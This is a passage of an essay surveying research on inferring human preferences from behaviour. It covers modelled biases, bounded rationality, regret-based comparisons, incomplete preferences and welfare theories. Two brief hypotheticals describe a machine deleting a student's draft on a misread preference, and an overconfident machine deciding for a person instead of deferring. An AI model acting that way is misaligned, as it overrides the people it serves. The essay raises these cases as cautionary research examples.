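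Evans and colleagues' program calculates how probable many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting and random error are, given a few of a person's choices. In one test, a simulated diner goes to a doughnut shop in two episodes out of three. In the third, he reaches a vegetarian café by a long detour that avoids the doughnut shop. The detour makes sense if he prefers the café and knows he would give in if he walked past the shop. The program put the probability that he prefers the café at 59%, even though he went there less often. A model without temptation inferred that he prefers doughnuts and could account for the detour only as random error.

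When Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, 54% thought the diner preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split, but it suggests that people don't simply count choices. In another experiment, 71 people explained one of two similar walks without being told what the diner liked or knew. They cited false beliefs and ordinary preferences more than temptation, suggesting for example that he might not have known a nearer doughnut shop was open.

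These experiments test whether the program agrees with human onlookers, not whether the onlookers are right. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

### Learning the bias from data

An observer who assumes the wrong bias can infer the wrong preferences. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights because the student underestimated the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

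Psychologists also don't have a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. They could then infer rewards by holding the network fixed and adjusting the rewards until its policy matched the behavior they had observed.

Because of the impossibility results, they could not do this without assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They tried two further assumptions separately. The first is that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks and learns from those how the person plans. The second is that the person is close to optimal, so the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusts to the person's behaviour.

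They tested both versions on simulated people moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly, some were short-sighted, and some were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Two kinds discounted hyperbolically, and one of those foresaw its own temptations. They tested each of the six kinds with and without random errors. The score was the true reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a share of the most it could have collected. The table shows the scores averaged over the six kinds.

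| How the observer modelled planning | People without random errors | People with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, assuming near-perfect choice | 96% | 48% |
| Network trained on perfect choice | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that started near-perfect and adjusted | 87% | 86% |

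Among the networks, only the two that learned from the person's own behaviour scored above 85% in both columns. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning from behaviour, since an exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward when the person planned perfectly, while the learned planners recovered less than 90%. That conclusion fits the left-hand column better than the right, because the exact calculation assumed almost no random error and did badly when people made some, as real people do. One that allowed for such errors might have done well in both columns, but the comparison does not include one.

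The assumptions are also harder to satisfy outside a simulation. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The method used 8,000 demonstrations from each simulated person, which would be hard to collect from a real person. The version that learns from known rewards also requires knowing what the person wanted in thousands of tasks. A programmer knows this about a simulated person because she wrote the reward function. For the woman with the videos, somebody would first have to work out what she wants, which is what the method is meant to do.

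### Mistakes as a result of limited thinking

Resource rationality explains many biases as results of the limits on people's time, memory and attention, so researchers can use it to predict errors that nobody has yet catalogued. For example, acting out of habit saves the effort of planning when time is short.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) used the idea in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* to infer goals from plans that fail. In one of their puzzles, a player in a maze tries to reach one of three coloured gems, using keys that each open one door. A player who wants the blue gem uses a key on the first door in the way, not realising that he needed to collect two other keys first. He can no longer reach the gem, but an onlooker can still see that he wanted it. The Boltzmann model handles this case badly because it ties the probability of an action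 to how well the action actually serves the goal, and this action made the goal impossible to reach.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suppose instead that the player searches possible moves until he reaches a limit, heads for the most promising position he has found, and plans again from there. Their program keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that predict his next moves.

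In a pilot study, eight people watched ten recorded games, six of which showed inefficient or failed play, and repeatedly judged which gem the player wanted. The program's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann observer. The program was also tested on games played by five real people. Three-quarters of the way through a game, its top guess was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a puzzle where players stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words.

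Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program outperformed the ordinary Boltzmann observer partly because it was faster. The ordinary Boltzmann observer did no better than chance in the maze because it could not finish its calculations. When the researchers showed another Boltzmann observer the full paths in advance, it picked the right gem in 80% of simulated games by the same point, compared with 74% for their own program.

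All these tests gave the program a short list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples (2024)* instead lets a program propose goals based on what it observes. If a player puts the letter *i* on top of *n*, for example, the program may propose that the player is spelling "pink". It still models the player's individual actions with a Boltzmann distribution.

How much a person thinks before choosing can itself be informative. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of someone who chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange one is harder to work out. The Boltzmann model predicts no change, because the route to the orange star is the same length as before. The paper's model infers both the person's goals and how many steps of search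 she performs. This takes less computation than one might expect, because many search methods improve an answer step by step, so running one for twenty steps also shows what a person would have done after five.

In mazes with simulated walkers, the model predicted 44% of moves exactly, and a Boltzmann model predicted 20%. But Jacob and colleagues generated those walkers with the same model, so the test mainly shows that it works when its assumptions are true. The model had almost no advantage with real people. It predicted 44.17% of chess moves correctly, compared with 43.77% for an established method that varies how players explore possible moves. In a game where one person describes a colour and another picks it out, the model was slightly better than the Boltzmann version in one comparison and slightly worse in the other.

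The inferred budgets were larger for stronger chess players, for games against stronger opponents, and for games with more time per move, as we would expect if they measure how far ahead people think. But the chess model assumed that every player wants to win, so it would presumably assign a small budget to a father who lets his daughter beat him, even if he could plan many moves ahead.

### Whether limited thinking solves the identification problem

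In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality may avoid the problem of telling wants from mistakes. The woman's mirror image, who wants sleep and reliably does the opposite of what she wants, is hardly making sensible use of limited effort. An observer who expects people to think as well as their resources allow can therefore consider her very unlikely, which a preference for simple explanations could not justify. By the same principle, the observer should give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought.

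Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could work in theory, by redefining many biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved, but they think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. For example, a taste for sugar may once have helped people survive, but that doesn't show what someone wants from her life.

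The objection about evolution applies less to a version in which people adapt their thinking to their own goals, but a practical difficulty remains, because nobody observes how much effort thinking takes. Suppose sleep is better for the woman by 3, as in the present-bias example, but putting the phone down takes effort with a disutility of 4. Watching then comes out ahead by 1, and with β at 2.2 she watches on 90% of nights. She would do the same if stopping took no effort and videos were better for her than sleep by 1. An observer who is free to assume any amount of effort can explain almost any behaviour.

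To do better, an observer needs separate evidence about how much effort it takes her to think through her choices, such as how those choices change when she has more time or fewer things to keep track of. Chess provides this evidence because time limits and player ratings vary and the goal is known. Her evenings provide less, and it isn't clear that limited computation is her problem at all. She can predict that she will be tired without searching through many possible futures, because she was tired this morning.

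### What a comparison reports

A model of people's judgements can also go wrong about the question they are answering. When raters compare two short clips of a robot or a simulated car, developers usually assume that they favour the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters instead compare how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

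$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward during the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where *V\** is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given position.

In one clip, a car speeds towards a wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In another, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. If a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −1, the first clip has a total reward of 0 and the second −1, so the usual model predicts that raters will favour the car heading for the wall. But the first driver began in a safe position and ended in one worth −100, so the regret is 100. The second driver could not have done better than a scrape, so the regret is 0. Most people would presumably favour the second clip, as the regret model predicts.

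Knox and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but replace total reward with regret. They prove that unlimited comparisons generated by this model identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The usual model lacks this guarantee in some settings, including when raters make no random errors and when each clip contains a single step. They also collected people's comparisons in a grid world, where the regret model predicted those comparisons better than the usual model and led to policies that served people's preferences better. The task involved no chance, so it did not test whether raters would blame a good decision for an unlucky result.

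The model changes how an observer should read the woman's morning remark. Suppose someone shows her a recording of last night that stops when she puts down her phone, and she says she should have slept. If she is comparing total rewards, the videos must have been worse than nothing, because the recording leaves out the tiredness that followed. If she is comparing decisions, she may have enjoyed the videos and still think she should have slept. With the earlier numbers, watching has a regret of 0 − (5 − 8) = 3, and sleep has none.

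This works only if she can recognise the better decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption will be less accurate where people have little expertise. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked. The woman may also judge differently at different times. At one in the morning, she may again give the tiredness half its weight and approve of another episode.

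The change probably matters less for chatbots than for cars. Knox and colleagues show that the two models agree when both clips start from the same position, have predictable results and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to the same prompt nearly meet these conditions, at least if the conversation ends there.

### Predicting choices without finding the mistakes

Researchers can now predict human choices without specifying either a reward function or a list of biases. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, further on Psych-101. This dataset contains more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of the training data better than specialised psychological models did in almost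 every experiment.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS (2026)* raises theoretical doubts about this, and says the case for Centaur treats its ability to reproduce human behaviour as a sign that it works in some way like people do. Even if it did, its predictions would not separate wants from mistakes, because they only describe a policy. An observer who knew the policy perfectly would still face the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

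Shah and colleagues' simulations show that a method can predict people's moves well but infer their rewards badly. One version of their method had a network learn the planner and the rewards together, without first training it to plan well. It predicted 69% of moves on new maps, on average, and was the most accurate of all their methods for every kind of simulated person. But a perfect planner pursuing the rewards it inferred collected only about 3% of the available reward. With the version that learned from known rewards, the planner collected about 90%, although that version predicted only 60% of moves.

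Evans and colleagues make the same point with a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict every cigarette and still miss what the smoker values. A system like Centaur, trained on enough people like the woman with the videos, might predict both that she will watch tonight and that she will say tomorrow that she should have slept, but its predictions would not establish which one was the mistake. A developer could ask the system which choices people tend to call mistakes, and it might answer well, but the developer would then be relying on what people say about mistakes, which is a different kind of evidence from their choices.

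## Choices between options that no single scale ranks

Even detailed models of human error usually give each option a single utility and attribute errors to how a person responds to those utilities. Two utilities are either equal or one is larger, so these models assume that a person either prefers one of any two options or finds them equally good. Economists call this assumption completeness.

The assumption that a single scale ranks all of a person's options is least plausible for large decisions. Suppose a student has been admitted to a law school and a music conservatory. She knows what both careers involve and prefers neither, but she would not call them equally good. This is a preferential gap, and philosophers call the two options incommensurable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to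 a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theorem depends on completeness, the assumption that a person comparing any two options either prefers one or finds them equally desirable. They granted that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can say neither which option they prefer nor that the two are equally desirable. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann said he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

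### The small-improvement argument

To an observer, a gap looks much like a tie. Joseph Raz and other philosophers distinguish them by making one option slightly better:

1. The student prefers neither law nor music.
2. She prefers law with a slightly higher salary to law without it.
3. She does not prefer law with the higher salary to music.
4. If she found law and music equally good, she would prefer anything better than law to music as well.

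So she does not find them equally good, and since she prefers neither, her preferences are incomplete. Raz considered such options incomparable. Ruth Chang argues that people can compare them and find them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

Someone could deny the fourth premise by supposing that the student treats options as equal when the difference is too small to matter. But the higher salary matters to her when she compares two law careers, so anyone who gives this reply has to explain why it stops mattering when she compares law with music.

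Others reply that one career is better for the student, or the two are equally good, but she doesn't know which is true, and a small rise in salary leaves her as unsure as before. Few philosophers in the field hold this view, and Wang (2025) rejects it in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang argues that the choice would have stayed hard even if Sartre's student had known exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. A defender of the uncertainty view could answer that he still wouldn't have known how much each consideration ought to count.

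The uncertainty view has a different problem. An uncertain person can weigh the possibilities by their probabilities. If law and music then come out equal, a guaranteed raise in one career should make her prefer it. Otherwise, she should already have a preference. To explain why she has none, a defender of the view has to add that her probabilities are imprecise, which makes her preferences incomplete after all, at least until she learns more.

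Another possibility is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. There may be many reasonable ways to weigh a salary against a life in music, none of them uniquely correct. The first premise would then be neither true nor false. Completeness would still hold in a sense, because every precise weighing ranks the two careers. But this is little help to an observer who wants the student's utility function, since nothing about her determines which weighing to use.

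### The same test in the Boltzmann model

Suppose a careers adviser asks the student every week whether she would accept the law place or the music place, and she names each half the time. Under the Boltzmann model, this implies that law and music have equal utility. If the law school then improves its offer by 0.5 units and β is 2.2, the model predicts that her odds of naming law will rise to $e^{2.2 \times 0.5}$, or about 3 to 1, which means she will name it 75% of the time. If she has a preferential gap, she may stay near 50%, because the improvement has not given her a preference.

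Say she now names law 52% of the time. A β of 0.16, which would mean she chooses almost at random, would explain this just as well. The adviser can check by asking her to choose between the old law offer and the improved one. If she picks the improved one 75% of the time, β has to be 2.2 for that choice and 0.16 for the other, although the improvement is the same. The adviser could give every pair of options its own β, but then the model would fit almost any set of choices between pairs, and the adviser could learn little from it about how the utilities compare.

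Even this pattern doesn't prove that she has a gap in her preferences, because her enthusiasm for law and for music may vary from week to week. When she is more enthusiastic about law, both law offers become more attractive by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. But when she compares law with music, the change in her enthusiasm can easily outweigh a small improvement in an offer. She could then have complete preferences every week and still give these answers.

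Larger improvements to the law offer might help distinguish varying moods from a gap in her preferences. If her moods vary smoothly, her chance of naming law should rise gradually as the offer improves. With a gap, it might stay flat until the improvement is large enough for her to prefer law. But a gap only means that she has no preference, so it doesn't determine what she will say. She might toss a coin, follow her parents' advice or repeat last week's answer.

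### Experiments with money

Reversals like those that Grether and Plott studied may mean that people lack a clear preference between some pairs of options, which is how *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) interprets them. Researchers can keep the assumption of completeness, and keep the mathematics simple, by asking about preferences in only one way. To look for gaps in preferences directly, experimenters have to give people a way not to choose.

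In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) offered people a choice between two urns of 100 red and black balls, with a prize of €15 for drawing the right colour. Urn A had a known mix and Urn B an unknown one. Over 21 choices, they changed Urn A by five balls at a time, from all red to all black, and left Urn B unchanged. Participants could pick an urn or let a fair random device pick for them. Anyone who judged Urn B by a single number could be indifferent at most once, because every step made Urn A better or worse.

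Of the 35 participants in the main analysis, 48% used the random device at least twice. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 others who made plainly inferior choices at the ends of the list, but found similar results with everyone included. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because when another group chose between Urn A and a guaranteed €7.50, 90% used the device at most once. A third group, who could win €20 from Urn B, tended to use the device at points where Urn A had better odds. We would expect this if they had a range of probabilities in mind for Urn B.

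Some people with complete preferences may also like to randomise, for instance to hedge against the unknown urn. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), added an experiment to separate this explanation from incomplete preferences. It measured how much people would pay to randomise, on the assumption that anyone who randomised because of a complete preference would pay something to do it. Roughly half of the participants had made puzzling first choices. Of these, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. The clear cases of incompleteness were therefore about a quarter of all participants.

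Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let 639 online participants say when they did not know how to rank two gambles. The gambles depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One paid \$2 for a verb and \$14 for anything else. Participants could also rank either gamble higher or rank them the same. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said that an algorithm would use the rankings to choose between two other gambles on the participant's behalf, and would ignore any "don't know".

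Although 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, they gave that answer in only about 3% of comparisons. They seemed to distinguish it from a tie. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Imprecise beliefs about the word of the day can't fully explain the "don't know" answers, because 37% of new participants still gave one at least once when the researchers told them the exact probability.

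Each participant also answered the same questions with only the first two answers available. Where they had stated a clear preference in the other version, their two answers conflicted 14% of the time, and 95% of participants contradicted themselves at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals may reveal gaps in preferences that people are unaware of, which would make incompleteness nearly universal. They also find that the questions with the most reversals were the ones other participants most often could not answer, which supports this view. But hard questions could cause both hesitation and ordinary mistakes, so the reversals could still be random errors, as the Boltzmann model would explain them.

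In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) object that Nielsen and Rigotti's payments did not guarantee that participants did best by answering honestly, and that participants could not teach the algorithm to randomise. In their own experiment, people bet on which of two shapes was larger. Everyone wants to bet on the larger shape, so any gap in their preferences must come from their beliefs. Many choices fitted standard expected utility, but even very flexible models with complete preferences could not explain many of the rest.

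These results make it hard to claim that everyone's preferences are complete, though gaps seem rare when people choose between simple gambles for small sums. Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well for such gambles. When they hid some of the payoffs and made others complicated, the share of people who said "don't know" at least once rose to 76%. None of the experiments involved a conflict like the student's, between things that matter to her in different ways.

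Raters who compare chatbot answers often have to pick one. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone who must choose between incomparable options will appear imperfectly rational to a machine, since she may choose differently when she sees the same options again. In their model, a robot can act, do nothing, or let the human decide. It always defers to a fully rational human, but it may not defer to an imperfectly rational one unless it represents its own uncertainty about what she wants. An overconfident machine could therefore mistake her inability to rank the options for poor judgement and decide for her.

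### Wishes that depend on the past

A sum of rewards has a second limit, which applies even to someone with complete preferences. Suppose the student may promise on Monday to phone her mother on Friday. Calling takes a little effort, and breaking a promise is much worse. In invented numbers, the utilities of the four possible weeks are:

| | She calls on Friday | She does not call |
|---|---|---|
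| She promised on Monday | −1 | −10 |
| She made no promise | −1 | 0 |

Calling is better than not calling by 9 after a promise, and worse by 1 without one. If the state on Friday records only the day, the rewards for calling and not calling must be the same in both weeks, so their difference can't be both 9 and −1. A reward on Monday would not help, because it adds the same amount whether or not she calls.

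Adding "promise outstanding" to the state solves the problem. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, advocates of reward functions argue that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be framed as maximising reward. But the number of states this requires can grow quickly. Twenty promises, each either outstanding or not, have more than a million combinations.

A utility function over whole histories can represent the value of keeping promises, but it is harder to infer because, without restrictions, such a function can fit any behavior by assigning high utility only to the exact sequence of choices the person made.

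One compromise is a reward machine, which is a short list of stages, each with its own reward function, and rules for moving between them. Making the promise moves the student from "nothing owed" to "call owed", and phoning her mother moves her back. If Friday ends while she still owes the call, she gets a reward of −10. The machine needs to store only the current stage, but somebody has to decide which events matter or infer them from behaviour. The machine also gives a single number at each step, so on its own it can't represent a preferential gap.

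### Keeping more than one scale

A vector-valued reward gives each option several numbers, one for each thing that matters. The student's might look like this:

| | Security | Creative freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 3 |
| Improved law | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Music | 4 | 7 |

To turn these numbers into a machine's choice, engineers often multiply each by a fixed weight and add the results. Wang describes self-driving cars that combine safety, comfort, progress and energy use this way, with weights that engineers set by running test scenarios. Because the total ranks every pair of routes, the car cannot treat any two as incommensurable.

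Another common method, Pareto optimisation, discards an option only if some other option is at least as good in every respect and better in one. It would discard the original law offer and keep the other two. But it also keeps options that are exactly equal, and options that nobody would hesitate to choose between. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where the method keeps the cake because it is better in one respect. Wang concludes that agents built on these methods cannot recognise a hard choice.

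A range of weights does better. Suppose the student thinks security deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight, and creative freedom the rest. At 40%, music beats law by 5.8 to 5, and at 60%, law beats music by 6 to 5.2, so she has no preference. Improved law scores 0.5 more than law at any weight, so she prefers it to law, but at 40% it still loses to music by 5.5 to 5.8. The model reproduces all the student's answers in the small-improvement argument, and implies that she would prefer law to music if it improved by more than 0.8. It also distinguishes a gap from a tie, where the scores would be equal at every weight, so Wang's criticism doesn't apply to every system with several objectives. But someone has to find the right range, because the machine can recommend almost nothing if the range is too wide, and the gap disappears if it is too narrow.

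Interval-valued utilities are more compact, since they keep only the lowest and highest score for each option. Law runs from 5 to 6, improved law from 5.5 to 6.5, and music from 5.2 to 5.8. Law and music overlap, which correctly indicates a gap. But law and improved law also overlap, even though the student prefers the improved offer. We could favour an option if both its lowest and its highest score are higher. That rule correctly puts improved law above law, but wrongly puts it above music too. The intervals don't record that the same weights apply to all three options.

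For some purposes, one criterion should always come first. Benavoli and colleagues propose that no amount of success at a machine's task should outweigh an instruction to shut down. A strict priority like this would be a poor model of the student, who would presumably give up a little security for a great deal of creative freedom.

A choice function returns every acceptable option from a menu, without assigning numbers to them. Offered law and music, the student accepts both. If the menu also includes improved law, she rejects the original law offer but still accepts music. If she had found law and music equally good, she would have rejected both in favour of improved law, so her choices show that she has not ranked one against the other. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment that collects such choices. Participants can select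 several items from a menu, and lose money if they later switch to one they had left out. The method needs a lot of data, since ten options make 1,023 possible menus. In everyday life, an observer usually sees only the one option a person took.

A machine that accepts several options also needs a rule for picking one, and picking arbitrarily can do harm over time. Suppose it trades the student's improved law offer for the place in music, then trades that place for the original law offer. Each trade is acceptable on its own, but she ends up with an offer she likes less than the one she started with. Some philosophers and economists have used examples like this to argue that rational preferences must be complete. The machine can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up, but it then has to remember those options.

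Wang thinks tossing a coin is fine when little is at stake, as in choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but seems wrong for someone in the position of Sartre's student. People can often resolve such hard choices by deliberating until they form a preference, even if they learn no new facts. To do the same, a machine would have to change its own objectives, and Wang thinks it is unclear whether developers should allow that.

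The machine could instead return the choice to people. In one project that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers. The policies made different trade-offs between deaths, fairness between regions, and the distance organs had to travel. The researchers ruled out any policy that was worse than some alternative in at least one respect and better in none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. A careers adviser could likewise tell the student to turn down the original law offer, and let her choose between the improved one and music.

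## Why satisfying a preference need not make a life go better

To draw any conclusion about a person's welfare, even an observer who knew all of her preferences, including any gaps in them, would have to assume that her life goes better when she gets what she prefers.

Many economists and philosophers accept this assumption as an account of what welfare is. According to the preference-satisfaction theory, or desire theory, getting what you want is good for you in itself, and nothing else is. According to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, most versions hold that stronger desires bring greater benefits when fulfilled, and that a desire can be fulfilled without the person finding out. For example, rain satisfies a farmer's desire for rain even if he sleeps through it, so "satisfaction" in this sense is not a feeling.

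Hedonists think that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. Objective theorists think some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whatever their attitude to them.

### Why people accept the theory

It is hard to see how something could benefit a person who would never take any interest in it. The philosopher Peter Railton called a conception of someone's good "intolerably alienated" if it might not engage him at all, even if he were rational and aware. An objective theorist has to say that friendship would benefit a contented hermit who wants none, but many people would sooner trust the hermit's own view of what is good for him.

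The theory also handles a thought experiment by Robert Nozick better than hedonism does. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Hedonism seems to imply that most of us would be better off in the tank. A desire theorist can answer that people want to raise a child or write a book, not just to have the experience of doing so.

Economists came to the theory by another route. In 1920 Arthur Pigou still thought welfare consisted of states of mind. He could not measure these directly, so he proposed to measure them through people's desires, and the desires in money. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated preference satisfaction as welfare itself. John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that the ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual "can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

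Harsanyi called this the principle of preference autonomy, and part of its appeal is that it seems to rule out paternalism. An official who accepts it cannot tell a citizen with no interest in opera that opera would be better for her than football. But the principle is about what is good for people, not who may decide. If banning football would give her more of what she wants over her lifetime, the principle implies that the ban would be good for her. Someone who still objected would be defending her right to choose, which they could do on any theory of welfare.

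### Cases that tell against it

Suppose a man longs for a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating it would satisfy his desire but make him ill. Heathwood, who gives this example, thinks even the simplest desire theory can explain why eating the pie would leave him worse off. On that theory, eating it would be good for him in itself, but the illness would frustrate many of his other desires, such as his desire to go hiking.

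The same reply applies to the woman who stays up watching videos. If tomorrow's tiredness will frustrate desires that together outweigh her desire for the videos, the theory implies that she would be better off asleep. So the theory does not support a machine that satisfies whichever of her preferences is strongest at the time.

Judging how well a life goes by adding up its satisfied desires can also give implausible results. Derek Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which would bring you neither pleasure nor pain, and he would give you as much of the drug as you needed. Each injection would add a satisfied desire to the total, yet few people would accept his offer. Parfit suggests counting only global preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of one, and most people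 would prefer a life without the drug. But some people never form preferences about their lives as a whole, and animals presumably can't, although their lives can still go well or badly.

People also want things for reasons that have little to do with their own good. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill, you act from sympathy when you try to stop it, and you are better off if you succeed. If you feel no worse but try to stop it because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment. Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One lets his friend choose, and is annoyed when the friend takes the large apple. The friend asks which he would have taken, and when he says the small one, the friend replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got it. The reply wrongly assumes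 that the boy's choice would have shown what was best for him, when he would have taken the small apple out of good manners and would still rather have eaten the large one.

Some desires concern events too remote to affect the person who has them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never finds out. The recovery satisfies his desire, but it hardly seems to make his own life go better. A desire theorist could add that satisfying a desire benefits someone only if she is aware that it has been satisfied. But this implies that a husband's secret affair does not harm his wife if she never finds out and it affects nothing else she cares about, which many people would deny.

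Finally, people may stop wanting what they cannot have. Jon Elster compared them to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice when a lack of options may have shaped those wants. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they had not thought of these conditions as unhealthy or felt angry about them. A survey of their preferences before the programme might have found few unmet wants. This is one reason Nussbaum judges how people fare by what they are able to do and be.

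A lowered ambition isn't always a sign of deprivation. A footballer who retires at 35 and comes to love coaching has also adapted to what is possible, probably for the better. Elster distinguishes adaptation that people don't notice from deliberate efforts to change what they want. Applying this distinction requires knowing how a preference formed, which a record of choices doesn't show.

### Counting only what appeals to a person

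In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) defends the desire theory by separating two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, you want whatever you are disposed to try to get, so you want to do everything you do voluntarily. In the other sense, you want only what genuinely attracts you, and Heathwood argues that only this sense matters to welfare. A man who voluntarily gives up a walk in the sunshine to comfort a depressed acquaintance can still truthfully say he didn't want to.

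Suppose you crave the last slice of pizza but let a friend have it, and you never regret the decision. In the behavioural sense, you got what you most wanted. But what appealed to you was eating the pizza, so on Heathwood's theory you gave up something good for your friend's sake, which seems right. If you had loved watching your friend enjoy the slice, his theory would count that as a benefit to you, while a theory that excluded all altruistic desires would not.

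Parfit's addict seems to take the drug without enthusiasm. He resembles a man imagined by Warren Quinn, who turns on every radio he sees but has no interest in hearing them. Neither man benefits on Heathwood's theory. If the drug appealed to the addict every morning and had no bad effects, Heathwood thinks it would be good for him, much as a new hobby would.

The theory also gives a plausible account of a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes. In the behavioural sense he gets what he most wants every day, yet he would call it a terrible month. Heathwood can agree, even though the smoker benefits later, because the cigarettes appealed to the smoker and abstaining did not.

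Heathwood's distinction deals well with commitment and compulsion but not with adaptation, because people can be genuinely attracted to the little they have. In his survey of the theory, Heathwood acknowledges that it may be unable to explain what is unfortunate about their situation.

The distinction also breaks the link between choice and welfare that made the theory useful to economists. Heathwood accepts that genuine attraction is harder to measure, because people don't always choose what genuinely attracts them, but he replies that making welfare easy to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare more likely to be true. He is right, but if his theory is true, the woman's nine nights of watching are only weak evidence that the videos are good for her, since she may find them delightful or may be too tired to put down her phone.

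### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the desire theory, which equates welfare with preference satisfaction. They point out that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that even when they are, false beliefs may lead people to prefer what is worse for them. But they argue that preferences can still be good evidence of welfare, since people usually care about their own good and know something about it.

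This is close to Pigou's view, except that Hausman and McPherson do not say what welfare consists of. The difference between welfare and evidence of it matters when someone can change the evidence. A high temperature is a sign of infection, but cooling the thermometer does not treat the infection. Likewise, persuading the women in Andhra Pradesh to want even less would have satisfied a larger share of their preferences without improving their lives.

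Hausman thinks preferences are good evidence of welfare when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) concludes that when preferences are not good evidence of welfare, there is little reason to satisfy them. This may seem too strong. A woman's wish to give her savings to famine relief is no evidence that the gift would benefit her, but a bank that refused to transfer the money would wrong her. Hausman could answer that the bank would be violating her rights, which he treats as a separate matter.

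This view avoids all the counterexamples by treating each as a case in which preferences are poor evidence. Its defenders must still show when preferences are good evidence, and Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that the strategy does not yet fully solve the problem. To find out whether a thermometer is reliable, we have to compare it with a measure we already trust. Without an account of welfare, it is unclear what we could compare preferences with. Defenders can appeal to things almost everyone accepts, for example that health and friendship are usually good for people. This is enough to identify the pie as a mistake, but the student could not use it to judge whether a preference for music, if she formed one, was a reliable guide.

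### What a better-informed self would want

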